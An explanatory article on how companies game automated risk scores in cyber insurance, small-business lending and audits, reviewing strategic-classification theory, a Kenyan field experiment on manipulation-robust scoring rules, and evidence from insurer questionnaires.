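# How organizations game automated risk assessments

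## Automated risk scores and the ways organizations respond to them

In an automated risk assessment, one organization, the *assessor*, relies largely on software to estimate how likely another, the *assessed party*, is to suffer or cause a loss. Insurers assess companies that want cover against hacking, lenders assess firms that want credit, large customers assess their suppliers, and regulators assess the firms they supervise. More recently, outside evaluators have begun to assess AI developers. Assessors cannot observe risk directly, so they compute a score from *signals*, such as answers on a form, results of a network scan, financial ratios, and documents. The assessed party benefits from a good score, often knows roughly what goes into it, and controls many of the signals. Some of the changes it makes to improve its score also lower its risk, while others affect only the signals.

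### One assessment from start to finish

When a manufacturer with 150 employees applies for cyber insurance, which covers the costs of a hack or a system failure, the insurer first collects information about the company's risk. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) lists the traditional inputs as industry, size, revenue and answers to a security questionnaire, and describes the answers as too imprecise for good underwriting (deciding whom to cover, and at what price). Insurers now add scans, in which software starts from the company's web domain, finds the servers and login pages that anyone on the internet can reach, and records outdated programs and faulty settings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI risks, describes how cyber underwriting moved over a decade from manual assessment towards such scans, which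 take minutes, while large clients with complex risks still get hands-on review. Some insurers also require a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the company's systems, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank.

A model then turns the signals into a score, using either a weighted checklist or a statistical model fitted to records of past breaches. Fitting a statistical model is awkward because scan data describe single machines and breach reports concern whole organizations, so the modeller has to aggregate the scan data by organization. *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) explains this problem and adds that many of the more than 30 million small and medium-sized firms in the United States have too little internet presence for a scan to reveal much about them. The insurer has to rely on other signals for those firms.

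Insurers use the score to help decide whether to offer cover, and if so, at what price and with what deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears). The Geneva Association reports that the insurer Allianz turned down an airport that had weak backups, little control over its vendors and no multifactor authentication for remote access.

After the insurer makes its decision, it may wait a long time for evidence of whether the score was right, because a breach may come in a month, in three years or never. Fire insurers in the late 1800s needed years of claims to discover that sprinklers reduced losses. Cyber insurers face a harder problem, since attackers may have changed their methods before the claims come in. A company that got its good score from a misleading signal will often get through the policy year without an attack, and the insurer then never finds out that the signal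 was wrong.

A business lender goes through the same steps with different signals. The US Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that guarantees private loans to small firms, publishes its rules, so anyone can follow the procedure in detail. Until March 2026 the main gate for its loans of up to $350,000 was a credit score from the company FICO. A borrower who scored above 165 could move quickly through prescreening, and the score itself often drove the approval, according to Experian's *The SBA SBSS Sunset* (2026), a credit bureau's account of the change. The procedure that replaced it, which SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026) sets out, has lenders analyse the applicant's credit history, with or without a scoring model of their own, and compute a debt service coverage ratio:

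$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{operating cash flow}}{\text{principal and interest due on all business debt, including the new loan}} \geq 1.10$$

Operating cash flow here means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, with some permitted adjustments. A firm with $105,000 of cash flow and $100,000 of payments due has a ratio of 1.05 and misses the 1.10 line by $5,000. The lender may take the cash flow from last year's statement, from that statement checked against a more recent interim one, or from a 12-month projection with its supporting assumptions. It must also read the last two months of statements from the firm's main bank account to confirm the firm's debts. If the cash flow is a forecast, the notice provides no comparable check on it beyond the lender's own analysis of the assumptions. A firm that misses the line can still apply under the SBA's other loan procedures.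 Whether the lender judged well may become clear only if the firm defaults, perhaps years later.

A company undergoing a compliance audit submits written policies, screenshots of settings, logs and training records. The auditor checks this evidence, often on a sample, against a list of requirements and issues a certificate or a list of deficiencies. Customers rely on the certificate when they sign a contract, without seeing the evidence. If a breach follows, the customers lose data, and the auditor may never hear of it. Regulators review documents in a similar way. *AI Becomes Part of the Machinery of UK Financial Supervision* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms in Britain, now uses AI tools for part of that work.

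### Which steps run by machine in 2026

Roughly, machines do much of the collecting and scoring, and people still make most of the decisions, at least the large ones.

Scanning is the most automated step. The insurer Markel scans every submission it receives, according to a testimonial on the website of Black Kite, which sells the scans. For scoring, the workhorse in banks is still a fairly conventional statistical model. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, describe workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. The banks scored credit mainly with models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of thresholds. None of the 13 let a model go on learning after deployment, because they wanted it to stay stable and auditable. That is sensible, but it also means that the rule stands still between updates, which gives applicants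 and their advisers time to work out where the thresholds lie. (The supervisors themselves warn against generalizing from so small a sample.)

Larger surveys show widespread adoption, but mostly at an early stage. In Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting, but most uses outside software development and fraud detection had not got past the pilot stage. Small-business lending in the United States was much less automated when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, last surveyed banks. Only 10% of banks had a scoring system that could even partly automate such loans, and 3% let a score approve a loan by itself, according to deBanked's *Only 10% of Banks Have a Credit-Scoring System* (2024). The agency collected those answers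 in 2022, as RegReport's *Half of banks using financial technology in lending to deal with compliance* (2024) notes, so the figures are probably too low for today. The SBA moved in the other direction in March 2026, when it replaced a single score with more analysis by the lender.

So far, insurers and banks have used language models mostly to read documents. Nearly two-thirds of 347 European insurers use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. XBRL International's summary of the results, *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026), lists uses including data extraction, document processing and support for underwriters, with strong human oversight. Banks use it for contract review and other document analysis, according to *Technology is neutral, governance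 is not*, a speech by Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board. *AI in Insurance* (2026) describes risk assessment as frequently delegated to pre-trained language models, a stronger claim than EIOPA's survey supports. The paper proposes a questionnaire that chooses each question based on what the insurer already knows about the applicant and flags answers that don't fit.

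The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 British financial firms in October 2026. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes. These figures understate how automated decisions are, because a fixed cut-off can approve or reject an applicant without any agent.

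Human approval is also a limited safeguard. Under the SBA notice, a lender that uses a scoring model records the score in the credit memorandum next to the acceptable range. A loan officer who sees a score well inside the range probably has little reason to ask what produced it. Distance from the borrower weakens the safeguard further. *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, found that banks with greater AI use lent significantly more to distant firms, about which they had less "soft" information, meaning the impressions a banker gets from knowing a business. The data end in 2019, but if the pattern has held, more of each decision now rests on signals that the borrower can prepare.

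### Improvement, gaming, misrepresentation and honest error

Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login such as a code from a phone, illustrates the possible responses well. It matters to insurers because attackers often get in through remote logins. In 2024 the insurer Coalition traced 45% of its claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to virtual private networks and another 18% to remote desktop software, figures that the Geneva Association reproduces. A scan from outside can find a remote login page, but it usually can't establish whether every account needs a second factor. So the insurer asks on the form whether the company has deployed multifactor authentication for remote access.

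If the manufacturer has not deployed the control, it can deploy it properly, for every account, and then answer yes. This is *improvement*, in which the signal changes because the risk has fallen.

An organization can also buy the product, enrol all its staff, and let them skip the second step whenever it's inconvenient. The answer "yes, deployed" is then literally true, but the risk has barely changed. *Gaming* means changing a signal to get a better score without lowering the risk the signal stands for, and it doesn't require lying.

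If the company answers yes but has deployed nothing, it is engaging in *misrepresentation*, which is gaming by making a false statement. The term applies whether the finance director knows the answer is false or ticks the box without asking anybody.

Finally, the IT manager may check every system on the company's inventory, find the control switched on, and answer yes, unaware that a server from an old acquisition still accepts a password alone. This is *honest error* because nobody distorted a signal for gain, though the answer is just as false and the server just as exposed.

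An insurer that sees only the answer "yes" cannot tell these four companies apart. The categories also overlap in practice. A company that answers "yes" after protecting its employees' logins but not its contractors' has partly improved its security and partly gamed the assessment. After a loss, insurers and policyholders fight in court over how much checking separates an honest error from a careless misrepresentation.

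It is also hard to tell gaming from improvement in the survey evidence. The Geneva Association cites one survey in which about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and another in which 76% had increased their security investment in order to apply. It takes these results as signs that insurance improves security. That may well be right, but the firms behind both surveys sell security products, and the figures could include companies that bought a product to satisfy an insurer and did nothing more with it. The surveys show that companies respond to insurers' requirements, but not how much of that response lowers risk.

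### Three older ideas behind the problem

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. According to a study cited by the Geneva Association, companies that regularly test their plans for responding to an attack are significantly less likely to have breach-related claims. If insurers start giving discounts for such tests, companies that hold a token exercise once a year will also report testing their plans, and those reports will become less useful for predicting claims. The correlation can also weaken without gaming. If careful companies were the ones that ran tests, part of the correlation came from their general carefulness, which a careless company doesn't acquire by adding a test.

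*Adverse selection* is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy when the seller can't tell them from safer ones. Cyber insurers are exposed to it because companies may know their own weaknesses better than the insurer does and may resist disclosing them.

*Moral hazard* arises after the contract is signed, because a party has less reason to take care when someone else will compensate it for losses. Some firms treat insurance as a substitute for security spending.

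An assessor uses signals to limit both problems by sorting applicants beforehand and by making insurance cover conditional on keeping controls in place. Gaming makes both methods less effective.

### Why organizations are harder to score than individuals

Individuals also game risk scores, for example by paying down a credit card the week before applying for a mortgage. Organizations have more opportunity to do so.

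Organizations hire advisers to help them prepare for risk assessments. Deepinfo's *Cyber Insurance Assessment*, a vendor's product page, offers a scanning tool to both underwriters and brokers. Underwriters can compare the scan with the answers on the application form, and brokers can help a client fix what is visible before the application is submitted. Closing an exposed port is a real improvement, but a company that fixes only what is visible may leave its worst vulnerability in place. *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026), a self-published guide, lists 20 questions that underwriters will ask about AI and the answers that "get the best rates". These sources show that this kind of coaching is available, but not how common it is.

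Organizations also apply repeatedly, and to many assessors at once. Cyber policies typically renew every year, so a company sees how its price or terms moved after it changed an answer. The manufacturer may need approval from an insurer and a bank, and an audit certificate for its biggest customer, in the same quarter, and it can reuse evidence that satisfied one assessor with the next. If one insurer refuses, the manufacturer can use what it learned from the refusal when it applies to another.

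An organization also has some choice over what the assessor examines and when. It may be able to put one subsidiary forward for certification and leave out the rest, or schedule the audit for the month after a clean-up. The SBA's rule also leaves some room for this. A firm with a poor last year and a hopeful forecast would prefer that the lender use the forecast.

The cost of gaming a score limits how much organizations do it, but real improvement can cost more. The Geneva Association gives the example of a $10,000 saving on a small policy, which is unlikely to persuade a company to invest $100,000 in security. Spending an afternoon on the wording of its answers costs much less. Mathematicians and economists have studied this comparison of costs and gains as a formal problem. It raises a question for anyone who uses such scores, which is when a score stays informative after the assessed parties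 learn how it works.

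## The theory of strategic responses to a scoring rule

A score can stay informative after the assessed parties learn how it works, but only if the signals it uses are too hard or expensive to change or the assessor allows for the changes in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem the mathematical form that most later work builds on. In its opening example, a school admissions office might count the books in a child's household because the number predicts how well the child does at school. Parents who learn of the rule can then buy books that nobody reads.

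### The assessor moves first

Hardt and colleagues describe scoring as a game with a fixed order of moves. With an assessor and an assessed party as the players, it runs like this:

1. The assessor publishes a rule $f$ and commits to it. The rule turns a signal $x$ into a pass, $f(x)=1$, or a fail, $f(x)=0$.
2. The assessed party, which starts with signal $x$, studies the rule and picks a new signal $x'$. The change costs it $c(x,x')$, and a pass is worth $v$ to it. Its *best response* is the $x'$ that makes $v f(x') - c(x,x')$ as large as possible.
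3. The assessor applies the rule to $x'$. The decision is correct if it matches what the party deserved on its original signal $x$.

The assessor picks the rule that will produce the most correct decisions, knowing that the party will respond to it in step 2. This is a Stackelberg game, the economists' term for a game in which one side commits first. Step 3 makes the strong assumption that only the original $x$ counts, so nothing the party does in step 2 makes it any safer, and any change it makes to its signal is gaming in this model.

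Suppose an assessor scores firms' security from 0 to 1. Firms with an honest score of 0.6 or more are sound and the rest are not, so the assessor sets the pass mark at 0.6. Passing is worth 0.5 to a firm, in some unit of money, and raising its score costs 2 per point. A firm will therefore spend up to 0.5, which is enough to raise its score by 0.25. A firm at 0.5 spends 0.20 to reach the pass mark and gains 0.30 overall. A firm at 0.35 breaks even (assume that it raises its score anyway). Every firm with an honest score of at least 0.35 therefore passes, and the assessor can't tell a firm that started at 0.4 from one that started at 0.6, because both now score 0.6.

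An assessor that expects this can set the mark at 0.85 instead. Firms at 0.6 can only just afford to reach it and firms below 0.6 can't, so every decision is correct again. Firms still inflate their scores, but only sound firms now find it worth the money.

The calculation is this easy because there is one signal with one price. Hardt and colleagues also found an efficient method for many signals, provided the costs are *separable*, which roughly means that each state has a price that doesn't depend on how the firm got there. The method learns from past examples and comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. On data about review spam from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were off. For arbitrary costs, they proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. *On the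 Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find even a locally optimal rule in every case. These two hardness results describe the worst case, and they probably matter little to an insurer with a twenty-item checklist.

### What a stricter mark costs sound firms

A firm with an honest score of 0.7 passes without spending anything when the mark is 0.6. If the mark rises to 0.85, the firm has to spend 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 to pass, even though it was already sound, and the spending doesn't lower anyone's risk.

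Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, named the average of this cost the *social burden* of a rule:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x':\, f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\middle|\; \text{the party is sound}\right]$$

If honest scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the example gives these figures:

| Pass mark | Lowest honest score that passes | Unsound firms that pass, as a share of all firms | Average cost to a sound firm |
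|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 15% | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 5% | 0.100 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.156 |

Milli and colleagues proved that the trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. Any rule more accurate than the naive mark also imposes a higher burden, and the most accurate mark imposes the highest burden of the marks worth considering. (Above 0.85, accuracy falls because sound firms start to give up.) An assessor that cares only about its own errors will choose the mark in the bottom row. Milli and colleagues think the best mark is usually somewhere in between. They also suggest raising the mark gradually, because applicants need time to learn how to game a new rule, and until they do, a strict mark mostly hurts honest applicants.

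So far every firm has faced the same price. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies what happens when one group can change its signals more cheaply than another. Suppose large firms, which have compliance departments, pay 1.25 per unit and can therefore move 0.40, while small firms still pay 2 and can move 0.25. If the assessor sets the mark at 0.85, it sorts the small firms correctly but accepts unsound large firms between 0.45 and 0.60. If it raises the mark to 1.0, it sorts the large firms correctly but rejects sound small firms between 0.60 and 0.75. At 0.9, it accepts unsound large firms between 0.50 and 0.60 and rejects sound small ones between 0.60 and 0.65. Hu and colleagues found that whenever the costs differ, the assessor's best single rule wrongly admits some of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged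 group.

They had social groups in mind, and the law often forbids setting separate marks for different groups. An insurer can treat large and small firms differently, so the result matters less for size than for differences the insurer can't see, such as whether the applicant has hired a good adviser.

Hu and colleagues showed that subsidizing small firms can leave both small and large firms worse off. Suppose an assessor sets the pass mark at 0.85 to avoid rejecting sound small firms, then subsidizes advisers who bring small firms' costs down to 1.25 per unit. Every firm can now move 0.40, so the assessor raises the mark to 1.0. A small firm at 0.7 now spends 0.375, up from 0.30 before the subsidy, and a large firm at 0.7 also spends 0.375, up from about 0.19. Only the assessor is better off, because it no longer accepts unsound large firms. Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist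 but didn't show that they are common.

Some evidence suggests that starting positions differ in practice, at least among individuals. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A lender that raises its cutoff score to guard against gaming therefore burdens creditworthy black borrowers more than creditworthy white ones. The study assumed how hard it is to gain a point, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

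### Rules that reward improvement

The models above leave out firms that raise their scores by becoming safer, which is the response a regulator would most like to see. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) let the assessed party choose among several kinds of effort, some useful and some not, and asked which rules lead it to choose the useful ones.

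Suppose an insurer scores two signals, a written recovery policy and the result of a test in which the firm restores its systems from backup. An extra point for the policy costs the firm 1 unit of money and leaves its risk unchanged. An extra point for the restore test costs 3 units and lowers its risk. If the insurer gives the policy a weight of $w_p$ and the test a weight of $w_r$, each unit of money adds $w_p$ to the score when spent on the policy and $w_r/3$ when spent on the test. The firm works on its backups only if $w_r > 3w_p$. The firm doesn't consider how well each signal predicted past losses, so an insurer that sets the weights by prediction alone may reward paperwork that doesn't lower risk.

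No choice of weights will stop a firm from faking a test report if faking it costs less than running a real test, because the insurer sees the same signal either way. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that a rule can induce a form of effort only if the party can't produce the same signals with less effort. They also proved that if any reasonable rule can induce a form of effort, a simple weighted sum can too, which is reassuring for the many assessors who use weighted checklists. Where no weights work, the assessor has to make faking more expensive, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes doing this through the risk of an audit.

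The insurer also has to know which signals belong in the useful group. For example, a discount for testing response plans improves safety only if the tests themselves reduce claims. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that anyone designing a rule to reward improvement has to solve a problem of this kind. The insurer usually can't do so from past claims alone. It could offer the discount to a random half of its clients and compare the two groups' claims a few years later, but this is slow and needs many clients.

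*On Classification of Strategic Agents Who Can Both Game and Improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) models gaming and improvement together. The assessor wants to accept as many deserving applicants as possible, including those who become deserving because of the rule. When applicants choose from a finite list of possible changes, an efficient method finds the best rule that never accepts an undeserving applicant. The problem becomes computationally hard if the assessor tolerates a few undeserving applicants, as all lenders and insurers do.

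### Why a manipulable signal should get less weight

Many scores set a price or a credit limit rather than a pass or fail, so the assessor must decide how much weight to give each signal. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, concluded that an assessor should commit to putting less weight on manipulable data than the data seem to justify. A model with one signal shows why.

Let the honest signal equal the quality the assessor wants to estimate, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score rises by $\beta$ for each unit of signal. Inflating the signal by an amount $d$ costs a firm $d^2/2g$, where $g$ measures how easily that firm can game, so its best response is to inflate by $g\beta$. If $g$ were the same for every firm, all signals would rise equally and the assessor could simply subtract the difference. The damage comes from differences in $g$. Suppose $g$ has a variance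 of 2 and is unrelated to quality. Once the assessor has subtracted the average inflation, its average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + 2\beta^4$$

The first term is the information the assessor loses by underweighting the signal, and the second is the noise from unequal gaming. A weight of 1 would produce no error if no one gamed the signal, but here it produces an error of 2, twice the error from ignoring the signal. The best weight is 0.5, with an error of 0.375.

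The weight of 0.5 is hard to stick to. An analyst who fits a regression to the data that firms produce under it will get a weight of about 0.67, and will be tempted to use that instead. The regression treats the current amount of gaming as fixed, but a higher weight would lead to more gaming. Frankel and Kartik point out that a company like Google can commit to holding the weight down when it ranks search results, whereas lenders in a competitive market will each use the weight that best fits current data. In the example, the weight in such a market settles at 0.59, which produces a larger error than 0.5. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extended this kind of analysis to scores based on several signals.

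The conclusion depends on a firm's ability to game the score being unrelated to its quality. If safe firms can move a signal more easily, the movement is informative, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on education as a signal to employers. A long technical questionnaire may work somewhat like this, since companies with competent security staff can answer it more easily, or it may just favour companies with good consultants.

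### Retraining on data the score has changed

Most companies that use machine learning respond to gaming by retraining their models on newer data. In the one-signal example, the analyst fits a regression to the signals that firms produced under the last rule and uses the result as the next rule. Starting from 1, the weight moves to 0.33, then 0.82, 0.43 and 0.73, oscillating toward 0.59. It oscillates because a low weight discourages gaming, which makes the data look trustworthy, so the analyst raises the weight again. If the variance of $g$ is above 4, the weight keeps oscillating indefinitely.

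*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that change what they predict, which includes strategic classification as a special case. It distinguishes a *stable* rule, which fits the data it produces, from an *optimal* rule, which has the lowest error after everyone has responded. Retraining can at best reach a stable rule, which here is 0.59, while the optimal rule is 0.5.

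Repeatedly retraining a rule can also do much worse than allowing for people's responses from the start. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule with three signals, the most predictive of which was also the easiest to manipulate. They chose the numbers to illustrate the danger. A standard regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next round raised it above 4,200 again, and the error kept alternating. A rule that allowed for the response from the start had an error of about 7. In each round, the retrained rule appeared to perform well on the data available to the analyst.

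An online lender finds out within weeks or months that a rule has failed, but a cyber insurer may wait years for enough claims to retrain its model, so each swing could last several renewal seasons.

### A field test in Kenya

The same researchers then ran what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed to withstand gaming. They chose Kenya because lenders there grant small loans through phone apps and judge borrowers by their phone habits. Gaming was already a known problem in such lending. The press reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

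Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead. In control weeks, behaviour earned nothing extra. In other weeks, the app paid a randomly assigned amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing texts were very easy to change, calls were harder, and the average length of a call was harder still. People near the top in gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those near the bottom.

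Finally, the participants faced complete scoring rules. The app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, say, high earners. Some participants got a standard rule and some got an adjusted one that allowed for the estimated costs. Some saw only the goal, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviours. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give an example formula in the study's online appendix: a participant starts with 200 shillings, loses 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and gains 5 for every 10 calls made. The adjusted rule for guessing income put about a quarter as much weight on outgoing texts as the standard rule did, but only slightly less weight on outgoing calls.

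Averaged over all the characteristics that the rules tried to guess, the typical errors in dollars (root mean squared errors) were:

| | Control weeks, no reward for behaviour | Reward, formula hidden | Reward, formula shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Adjusted rule | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

The adjusted rule did slightly worse than the standard rule on ungamed data, as the theory predicts, but its error was 11% lower once people could see the formula. Showing people the standard rule's formula raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Showing them the adjusted rule instead produced an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). Both estimates are rough, and for income alone the adjusted rule's advantage wasn't statistically significant.

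So the central idea works outside a simulation, with real people and money. But participants gamed the rule much less effectively than the model predicted. When they were shown the formula, the standard rule's error was 4.64, compared with a predicted 7.78. Participants who saw only the goal often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, for example by making fewer calls when the rule rewarded calls.

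There are also reasons to be cautious about applying the results to insurers and auditors. Phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so there was little information to protect from manipulation. The stakes were a few dollars a week, and no participant hired a consultant. The rules also targeted fixed characteristics, such as income, that participants couldn't improve by making more calls. By contrast, a company that installs a security control to raise its score may actually become safer. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, explicitly excludes such cases from its model.

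The method of measuring how hard each input is to game may be the most transferable part. An insurer could vary the discount for one control at a time and see which answers change. Asking people to guess is cheaper but less reliable. When 171 people, including specialists, predicted how Kenyans would respond, their guesses correlated with the measured difficulty at only 0.30.

### If the assessed parties don't calculate

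Most of this work assumes that the assessed party finds its best response, and the gap between predicted and actual gaming in Kenya is relevant to that assumption. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with behaviour taken from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People in the model feel losses more than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give small probabilities too much weight.

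They describe two ways a rule can fail if it assumes that everyone calculates perfectly. In *over-defence*, the assessor guards against gaming that never happens. With the pass mark at 0.85, a sound firm that honestly reports its score of 0.7 fails, and if most firms behave like that, the assessor would have done better to leave the mark at 0.6. In *under-defence*, parties change their signals more than the assessor expected. Under a simple pass mark, passing by a wider margin than necessary does no harm, but unsound firms can pass by spending more than a pass is worth. For example, a firm at 0.5 might spend 0.70 to reach 0.85 because its managers are terrified of losing cover.

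Lv and colleagues built these biases into the assessor's calculation and report that the resulting rules perform well on synthetic and real-world datasets. But the assessor needs to know which biases its applicants have, which may be no easier to learn than their costs. The evidence for prospect theory also comes mostly from individuals. A company that renews its policy every year with a broker's help probably gets closer to the best response than a phone user in Nairobi with a week to earn a few dollars. A small firm filling in its first application may not get close.

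An assessor can check part of this theory in its own records. If firms accurately calculate what they need to pass, their scores should cluster just above the pass mark, and the cluster should move when the mark does. If there is no cluster, a stricter mark will mostly turn away honest firms. A cluster is harder to interpret, because firms that made real improvements also have little reason to exceed the mark.

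## Cyber insurance questionnaires and checks after a loss

An answer on an insurance form is about the easiest signal for an organization to change, because it only has to write "yes." A false "yes" costs the company money only if it suffers a loss and the insurer checks the answer and then refuses to pay. Cyber insurers rely heavily on the threat of refusing to pay because they verify few answers thoroughly before they sell a policy, especially to small firms.

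### From the form to the premium

Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, collected 68 application forms from Britain, the United States and Australia, dated 2016 to 2023. The average form had 26 security questions, but some had fewer than five and one had 168.

Adriko and Nurse compared the forms with Cyber Essentials, a short list of basic controls that the British government promotes. Firewalls appeared on 84% of the forms, malware protection on 79% and security updates on 74%, but control over who can log in to what appeared on only 60%. Governance and recovery after an incident also got little coverage. An earlier study of 24 forms from 2008 to 2016, which they set out to update, concluded that insurers concentrated on controls against losses they would have to pay for, such as malware defence, backups and encryption. Insurers paid less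 attention to whether the applicant kept an inventory of its hardware and software, without which a company can't be sure that its other answers are right.

Insurers then use the answers to set a price. American insurers have to file their pricing schemes with regulators, and *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) analysed 26 schemes filed in California. The price depended on industry, revenue, past claims and the controls the applicant reported. Under one scheme, $1 million of data breach cover for an information firm with $40 million of revenue cost $3,630. Discounts for reported controls could be as much as 25%, or about $900 in this case, and the individual underwriter decided the exact amount.

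Panda and colleagues also interviewed nine underwriters in Britain. Eight used self-reported application forms, seven telephoned applicants, three used external audits and one used on-site audits. The sample is tiny, and outside scans have since become more common, but a focus group of 12 insurance professionals described a similar pattern. According to *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, by Nurse, Axon and colleagues, insurers meet the security chiefs of large clients and read detailed reports. For small clients they may have only the form, because there are too many applicants to examine closely and insurers that demand more lose them to competitors.

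Documents are the other main check. A breach response expert in the focus group wanted to see applicants' penetration test reports, although insurers might not fully trust a report that they hadn't commissioned. Applicants can also forge documents, and insurers may not have given this much thought. Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Filed Deepfakes Under Cybersecurity*, describes a search of 76 company filings from 49 insurers and reinsurers. Six of the companies mentioned deepfakes, and none connected them to the evidence used in underwriting or claims. (Clearspeed, which sells voice-based risk assessment, commissioned the search.)

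Competition limits how much an insurer can demand. One underwriter in the focus group thought that a company that had improved nothing in 12 months should pay more, because cyber risk changes so quickly, but conceded that an insurer raising the price by 5% or 10% would lose the client to a rival charging last year's price. This pressure has probably grown, because American cyber insurance rates fell by an average of 5% in the last quarter of 2024, the first quarterly fall after seven years of increases, according to the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2025).

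### When nearly every applicant says yes

Hinton (2026) reports in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* that "yes" answers to the question about multifactor authentication in the insurance broker Marsh's application tool have approached 90% to 100% across almost all organizations. Marsh concluded that knowing whether an organization has the control no longer helps much in telling good risks from bad ones.

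This resembles the theoretical result that sound and unsound firms end up with the same score, but some of the convergence must be real improvement. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor Kaseya in which insurance or compliance requirements prompted security spending as often as attacks did. Of the 1,132 IT professionals surveyed, 36% named multifactor authentication as the security practice that caused the most friction, twice as many as named any other, which might lead firms to deploy it only partly.

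Insurers can respond with more precise questions. Hinton describes a manufacturer that lost £150,000 even though it required a second factor on every account. It accepted codes sent by text message, and an attacker intercepted the finance chief's login details and made fraudulent transfers. The company could have truthfully answered "yes" to the standard question. A policy paper from October 2026 therefore proposes that insurers ask which login methods a company allows, and whether its high-risk users must use a "phishing-resistant" one, which won't complete a login on a fake website. Yubico, which sells phishing-resistant security keys, worked on the paper.

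Marsh has better evidence, because it compares applicants' answers with their later claims. Reinsurance News reports that phishing-resistant authentication was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other kinds of authentication. For endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of attack, each 25% increase in deployment across laptops and workstations was associated with a further 10% reduction. These are correlations based on applicants' own answers. If some firms falsely reported a control, the comparison probably understates its value. But part of the correlation may exist because firms with these controls are more careful in general, as may also be true for tests of response plans.

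More precise questions mainly help against companies that would exploit vague wording. A company willing to lie can still tick the new box, and every added question gives an honest company another chance to make a mistake. Even so, insurers have begun to ask for more information, including companies' AI usage guidelines and inventories of AI systems, according to a consultant interviewed in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026).

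### Why answers turn out to be wrong

Some applicants lie, but an answer can also be wrong because the question was unclear. Nurse and colleagues give the example "Do you perform penetration tests on a quarterly basis?", with only "yes" and "no" as options. A company that tests every month may feel obliged to tick "no", which makes its security look worse than it is. Applicants can also interpret a vague question in whatever way suits them.

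Partial deployment causes trouble for a similar reason. A company that has protected 60% of its users can't accurately answer a yes-or-no question. Answers can also go out of date. The focus group said insurers collect little information between selling a policy and renewing it, and a client may not have to report an acquisition that adds less than about 15% to its revenue. A company could therefore answer every question correctly in January and buy a badly protected subsidiary in March without telling its insurer.

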